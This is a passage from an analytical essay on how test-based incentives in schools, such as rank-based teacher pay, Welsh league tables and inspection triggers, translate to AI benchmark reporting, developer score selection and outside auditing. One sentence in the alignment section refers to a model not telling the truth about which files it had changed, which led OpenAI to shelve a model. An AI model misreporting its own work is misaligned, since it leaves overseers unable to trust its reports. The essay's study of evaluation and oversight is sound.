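The board must also set the prize for a win. If R is the value of one more mark of learning, the right prize is R/h(0), where h(0) is how much one extra mark raises a pupil's chance of beating an equally well-taught match. Suppose luck typically moves each pupil's result by 10 marks. One extra mark then raises the chance of winning by about 2.8 percentage points. If a mark is worth $20, the prize should be $20/0.028, or about $710, so that each extra mark brings the teacher an expected $20. The expected gain is the same for weak and strong pupils, so she has no reason to concentrate on those near a pass mark.

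Barlevy and Neal acknowledge that the scheme does nothing to stop outright cheating, and that it rewards teachers only for skills on which a test can rank students. A teacher could still neglect curiosity or creativity, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

In a randomised trial in 216 schools in western China, *Pay by Design* found that teachers paid by rank got better results than teachers paid by class averages or average gains. An earlier version of the paper reports that the teachers paid by rank also taught more intensively, and that pupils of all abilities benefited. Results elsewhere favour ranks less clearly. In Tanzania, a simpler bonus for each skill that pupils mastered raised scores at least as much as pay by rank, perhaps because teachers could see exactly what they had to do. In Rwanda, a scheme that combined pupils' ranks with teachers' attendance, preparation and classroom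 practice raised learning by about 0.16 standard deviations in its second year. These trials are good evidence that teachers respond to how a board turns scores into pay, but they weren't designed to find out whether a constantly changing test would prevent coaching.

### Wales after league tables

A government can also lower the stakes. From 1992, ministers published exam results for every secondary school in England and Wales, and newspapers turned them into league tables. In July 2001 the recently created Welsh government stopped publishing the results, while England continued. Because the two countries otherwise had nearly the same curriculum, exams and inspections, *A natural experiment in school accountability* (Burgess, Wilson and Worth, 2010) could use similar English schools to estimate what would have happened in Wales if publication had continued. It compared results at age 16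 before and after the change, allowing for pupils' earlier attainment and for differences in poverty and spending.

Without the tables, Welsh pupils lost an average of 1.92 grades in total across their GCSEs, the separate subject exams that pupils take at 16, or about one grade in each of two subjects. This drop of 0.086 standard deviations is enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 47th. The share of pupils with at least five good passes, the figure newspapers used to rank schools, fell by 3.4 percentage points. Schools in the top quarter of the tables showed no effect, and schools with the poorest pupils lost most.

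Burgess and colleagues call the effect sizeable, about what optimistic estimates would predict for a 30% change in class size. The IFS, a British institute that studies public spending, calls it small. Both descriptions are reasonable, because publishing results costs far less than hiring teachers.

It is harder to say whether Welsh pupils learned less, because the researchers had no audit test and measured results on the exams that English schools were still under pressure to raise. They point out that total grades fell about as much as the newspapers' preferred figure. This is evidence against the idea that English schools gamed that figure by concentrating on pupils close to a fifth good pass, but not against general coaching for the exams, which would have raised both figures in England.

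Results from PISA, an international test with no penalties for schools, can't settle the question. According to a timeline in Tes, Wales's results were disappointing in the round released in 2007, and it fell further behind the rest of the United Kingdom in 2010. But Wales first had its own PISA results for 2006, so there is no earlier figure to compare them with. Burgess and colleagues also raise the possibility that Welsh teachers turned towards a broader education once the tables stopped, though their data could not show this.

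The exam results influenced policy anyway. Wales began grading its schools again in 2011, and the University of Bristol's *Raising school attainment and informing parent choice* reports that the study was called "quite seminal research" for that decision. Wales has since replaced grading with self-evaluation by schools. The IFS would like report cards for schools and regular figures on pupils' skills, without a return to league tables.

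Ending the tables also gave schools more choice about what to publish. When Burgess and colleagues checked websites and annual reports in Cardiff, 12 of 17 secondary schools gave their latest headline result. The five that didn't had significantly lower results than the local average. The same thing happened in Plymouth, England, where official tables continued but only six of 16 schools published their own results, and all six were above average.

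### Fifteen incentive programmes

The National Research Council's *Incentives and Test-Based Accountability in Education* (2011) covers 15 programmes that attached rewards or penalties to test results. Its committee looked for evidence from low-stakes tests, which the Welsh study lacked. It left out studies with no comparison group. It also left out studies that only compared schools just above and just below a penalty threshold, because that comparison can't measure the effect of a whole programme.

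Penalties for schools, like those under No Child Left Behind, had some of the larger effects, around 0.08 standard deviations. That is close to the size of the Welsh loss, but it was measured on tests that teachers had little reason to coach for, so it is better evidence of learning. The gains were mostly in elementary mathematics, and several programmes had no effect. Exams that pupils had to pass to finish high school reduced the graduation rate by about two percentage points without raising achievement. Rewards for graduating that left the standard unchanged looked more promising.

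The committee wanted officials to keep experimenting with incentives but to judge the results by measures with no rewards attached. But Koretz observes that policymakers usually gain nothing by making studies of score inflation possible, since those studies would most likely show that their success was smaller than it looked.

How officials turn scores into consequences can also affect which pupils improve. The full text of the review, from the National Academy of Sciences, the council's parent body, describes North Carolina, where schools faced two accountability systems at once. The federal system counted pupils who passed, and the state system counted gains at every level. Schools at risk of federal penalties improved the scores of weaker pupils, while those at risk under the state system improved the scores of both weaker and stronger pupils.

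The review also describes a proposal for low scores to trigger a thorough inspection of the school instead of an automatic penalty. Inspectors would look for other evidence before deciding what was wrong. The test would still be used but would matter less. Inspecting only some of the schools would also save money.

The weakness is that a school with excellent scores never triggers an inspection, even if it has stopped teaching science. An authority that can carry out 100 inspections could use 80 on the lowest-scoring schools and 20 on schools drawn at random from the rest. If one in five of the rest had dropped science, the random inspections would find about four of them, and the chance of finding none would be about 1%.

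### Who sets the stakes in AI

Ho and Polikoff suggest asking who holds whom accountable in any system of this kind, by what means and with which scores. For American schools, most of the answers are in state and federal law. AI developers are accountable mainly to customers, investors and journalists, who reward them with sales, money and attention. Much of the evidence these groups use consists of scores that the developers chose and calculated themselves.

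Small scoring choices can change which model ranks first. In *Introducing GPT-5* (August 2025), OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified. The score covered only the 477 of 500 problems that OpenAI had confirmed would run on its systems. Two days earlier, Anthropic had announced a score of 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 on all 500. If OpenAI had counted the missing 23 as failures, GPT-5 would have scored about 71.5%, below Claude Opus 4.1.

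The number of attempts also affects the score. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported 72.5% on the same benchmark for a single attempt, and 79.4% when it generated several attempts and used another model to help pick the best. Both companies disclosed these choices in notes, but a headline usually gives only one score.

Developers also choose which benchmarks appear in an announcement. Suppose four companies have equally good models and there are 40 benchmarks. Each company will lead on about ten of them by luck alone. If each publishes a table of only those ten, every company will seem to be ahead, even if every figure is accurate. This is similar to the private testing on Chatbot Arena but milder, because it needs no extra versions of the model.

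Some developers help build the tests. OpenAI produced SWE-bench Verified, HealthBench, GDPval and PaperBench. It also paid Epoch AI to create FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of OpenAI's role only after the company announced a record score in December 2024. Epoch AI arranged to hold back 50 problems as a check.

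A developer's benchmark doesn't always favor its own models. When OpenAI introduced GDPval, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest. Companies also report results on difficult tests. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 included the Remote Labor Index, on which the model failed most projects. But Fable 5.2 also outscored the OpenAI model in the table by a wide margin, and a company has much less reason to publish results on a difficult test when its model trails a competitor's.

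Outside bodies can remove some of this discretion. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, picks a set of tests and runs them itself, so a developer can't leave out a bad result. Its choices still depend on which tests exist. When it revised its main index in January 2026, it added a version of GDPval, which OpenAI had built, and most of the other tests had answer keys or programs to score them. An index can use the formula that Haupt and colleagues derived for benchmark weights to give more weight to neglected abilities, but its makers can't stop a newspaper from reporting only the coding score.

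### Applying the school remedies to AI

No single authority in AI provides the reward for scoring well, so none can reduce it as the Welsh government did when it stopped publishing school league tables. Anyone can run a public benchmark, and if every independent index closed, some developers would still publish their own tables. The schools in Cardiff and Plymouth suggest which ones would not.

A large customer comes closest to having a school board's powers, because it controls both a test and a reward. Suppose a hospital group wants a model to draft discharge letters. The group can write its own cases, have its doctors grade the drafts and award the contract on the results. It can also follow Neal by keeping a second set of cases that doesn't affect the contract and using it to monitor the model after each update. This requires no new institution, but the customer needs enough staff to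 do it, and the results help other buyers only if the group shares them.

It is harder to keep stakes out of monitoring that covers the whole field. NAEP manages it partly because it tests a sample of pupils and gives most schools no score of their own, so a head teacher has little to gain from preparing for it. An AI evaluator that names the best model gives developers a reason to prepare for the test. One answer is to publish trends without naming models. The UK's AI Security Institute came close to this in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which described progress across more than 30 models and did not rank developers. But the institute has depended on developers' cooperation for early access, and there are so few leading companies that readers may guess whose model is whose. A full equivalent of NAEP would need a legal right to test models, and no such body exists.

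Ranking needs less change because AI leaderboards already rank models, but they lack Barlevy and Neal's way of turning ranks into rewards. Barlevy and Neal's scheme compares pupils who started at the same level and pays for each comparison won, so a small lead earns only a little more. On AI leaderboards, most public attention goes to the top model, and a few questions or a lucky training run can decide which model that is. A customer could come closer to the school scheme by comparing models of similar price and dividing its work among several good ones. Ranking also encourages everyone to work harder, which school boards want, but this is less clearly desirable when companies are competing to release powerful models quickly and gain some of the extra speed by cutting safety testing.

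The trigger is the easiest part to borrow. A developer can run cheap automatic tests on every version of a model and send a version to human experts when a score looks worrying. As with schools, a version with excellent scores may still have problems the tests miss, so the experts should also examine some versions that passed every test.

### Several measures and the people affected

In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) propose changing how organisations use metrics rather than looking for a perfect one. Their preprint recommends using several metrics, combining them with qualitative accounts, and involving a range of people, especially those a system will affect most. The 2022 journal version added outside audits of algorithms.

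They give examples of what can go wrong with a single metric. Researchers once tried to predict strokes from medical records and found that a past colonoscopy or an accidental injury was among the best predictors. The records showed who had been diagnosed with a stroke, so the model had largely learned to identify people who see doctors often. At the American bank Wells Fargo, managers treated the number of products per customer as a sign of lasting relationships. Under pressure to raise that number, employees opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts.

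A set of metrics is harder to game than a single one. Thomas and Uminsky cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on hours billed alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring. The advice to use several metrics fits the experiments on surrogation, where people paid on several measures were less likely to mistake a measure for the goal. But several metrics help only if they leave out different things. If ten coding benchmarks all relied on unit tests, none of them would measure readability.

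Qualitative accounts can show when a number is unreliable. In the English emergency departments that Bevan and Hood studied, official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they were. Patients can misjudge how long they waited, but a 21-point gap was a good reason to look at how hospitals were counting.

These proposals rest on case studies, mostly of failures, which don't show how much each proposal would help. A developer could adopt the first two today. Involving the people affected is harder, because a company can consult them and then ignore what they say.

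### Alignment without an answer key

Better metrics may not be enough for some questions. In *Position*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue that AI research succeeded with benchmarks because its original question, whether machines can behave intelligently, has answers that can be checked. A photograph either contains a bird or doesn't, and the rules of Go are fixed. Whether a machine is aligned, interpretable and safe depends on standards that people dispute and revise. They argue that without a ground truth to check against, people have to settle the criteria by deliberation.

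Reasonable criteria for fairness can conflict. Suppose a program flags people who it predicts will miss loan payments. Half the people in one group will miss payments, as will a fifth of those in another. In each group, the program catches 80% of the people who will miss payments, and 80% of those it flags do miss them. By those two standards it treats the groups alike. But it must then wrongly flag 20% of the reliable payers in the first group and only 5% in the second. More data cannot settle which kind of equality matters more.

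The division is less clean than Lotfi and colleagues suggest. Some alignment questions have an answer, such as whether a model told the truth about which files it had changed. OpenAI relied on evidence of that kind when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Many tests of ability, such as grading cover letters, depend on disputed standards. Deliberation and measurement can also work together. The physicians who wrote HealthBench's criteria had to decide what a good answer was, and a model could then check for it. Deciding who takes part is harder. Doctors can reasonably settle the safe dose of a painkiller, but they have no special authority over how far a model should defer to a patient who wants to ignore their advice.

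Lotfi and colleagues also fear that benchmarks lead researchers to abandon ideas before anyone knows what those ideas are good for. The LSTM, a kind of neural network introduced in 1997, attracted little interest while rival methods did better on benchmarks, but it later powered voice assistants. The mathematics behind backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, first appeared in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis about rounding errors.

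They concede that all their examples eventually succeeded, so nobody can count the good ideas that disappeared. They compare keeping a variety of ideas to protecting species without knowing which will prove essential. That is a fair argument for some variety, but it can't show how much is worth supporting. The Finnish thesis is also weak evidence against benchmarks, since it came from another field and predates their central role in AI research.

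Their remedies change the stakes for researchers. A conference could score papers under several sets of rules, one favouring novelty and another benchmark results, and accept the best from each. It could also draw lots among papers of nearly equal merit. Funders could support for a limited time work that no benchmark can yet assess, and check later what came of it. Organisers and funders could start on this without a new institution, but it would do little to change the incentives of companies that sell models. Lotfi and colleagues also admit that some of the protected work would fail.

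They also warn that governments are beginning to write benchmarks into regulation, where a poor choice would be much harder to revise than a research habit.

### Outside auditors from December 2026

Outside checks on AI developers in the United States currently depend on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. (The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence".) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

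Auditors could make published scores much more informative if they could see a company's records. They could check how many versions of a model the company tested before publishing one result, and whether the training data contained the test questions. They could also list the benchmarks the company ran but left out of its announcement. Developers would then find it harder to report only their luckiest results. If auditors could also choose some of the tests, developers would have less control over what gets measured.

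How much of this happens will depend partly on who pays the evaluator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a different arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hire and pay the auditors who measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other teams to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The reform combined several changes, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

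Under the accord, the companies hire their own auditors. Copying the Gujarat reform would require a body that collects fees from developers, assigns auditors and checks their work, and no such body exists for AI. Limited access is another problem. Although METR had unusually good access to Anthropic in 2026, Anthropic ended one of the planned checks midway and redacted much of the evidence.

The auditors in Gujarat also had a legal limit to measure against. Auditors who start work at AI companies in December will have no minimum standards until the end of January. The standards due then concern internal controls, which do not have to include the choice of what to measure.
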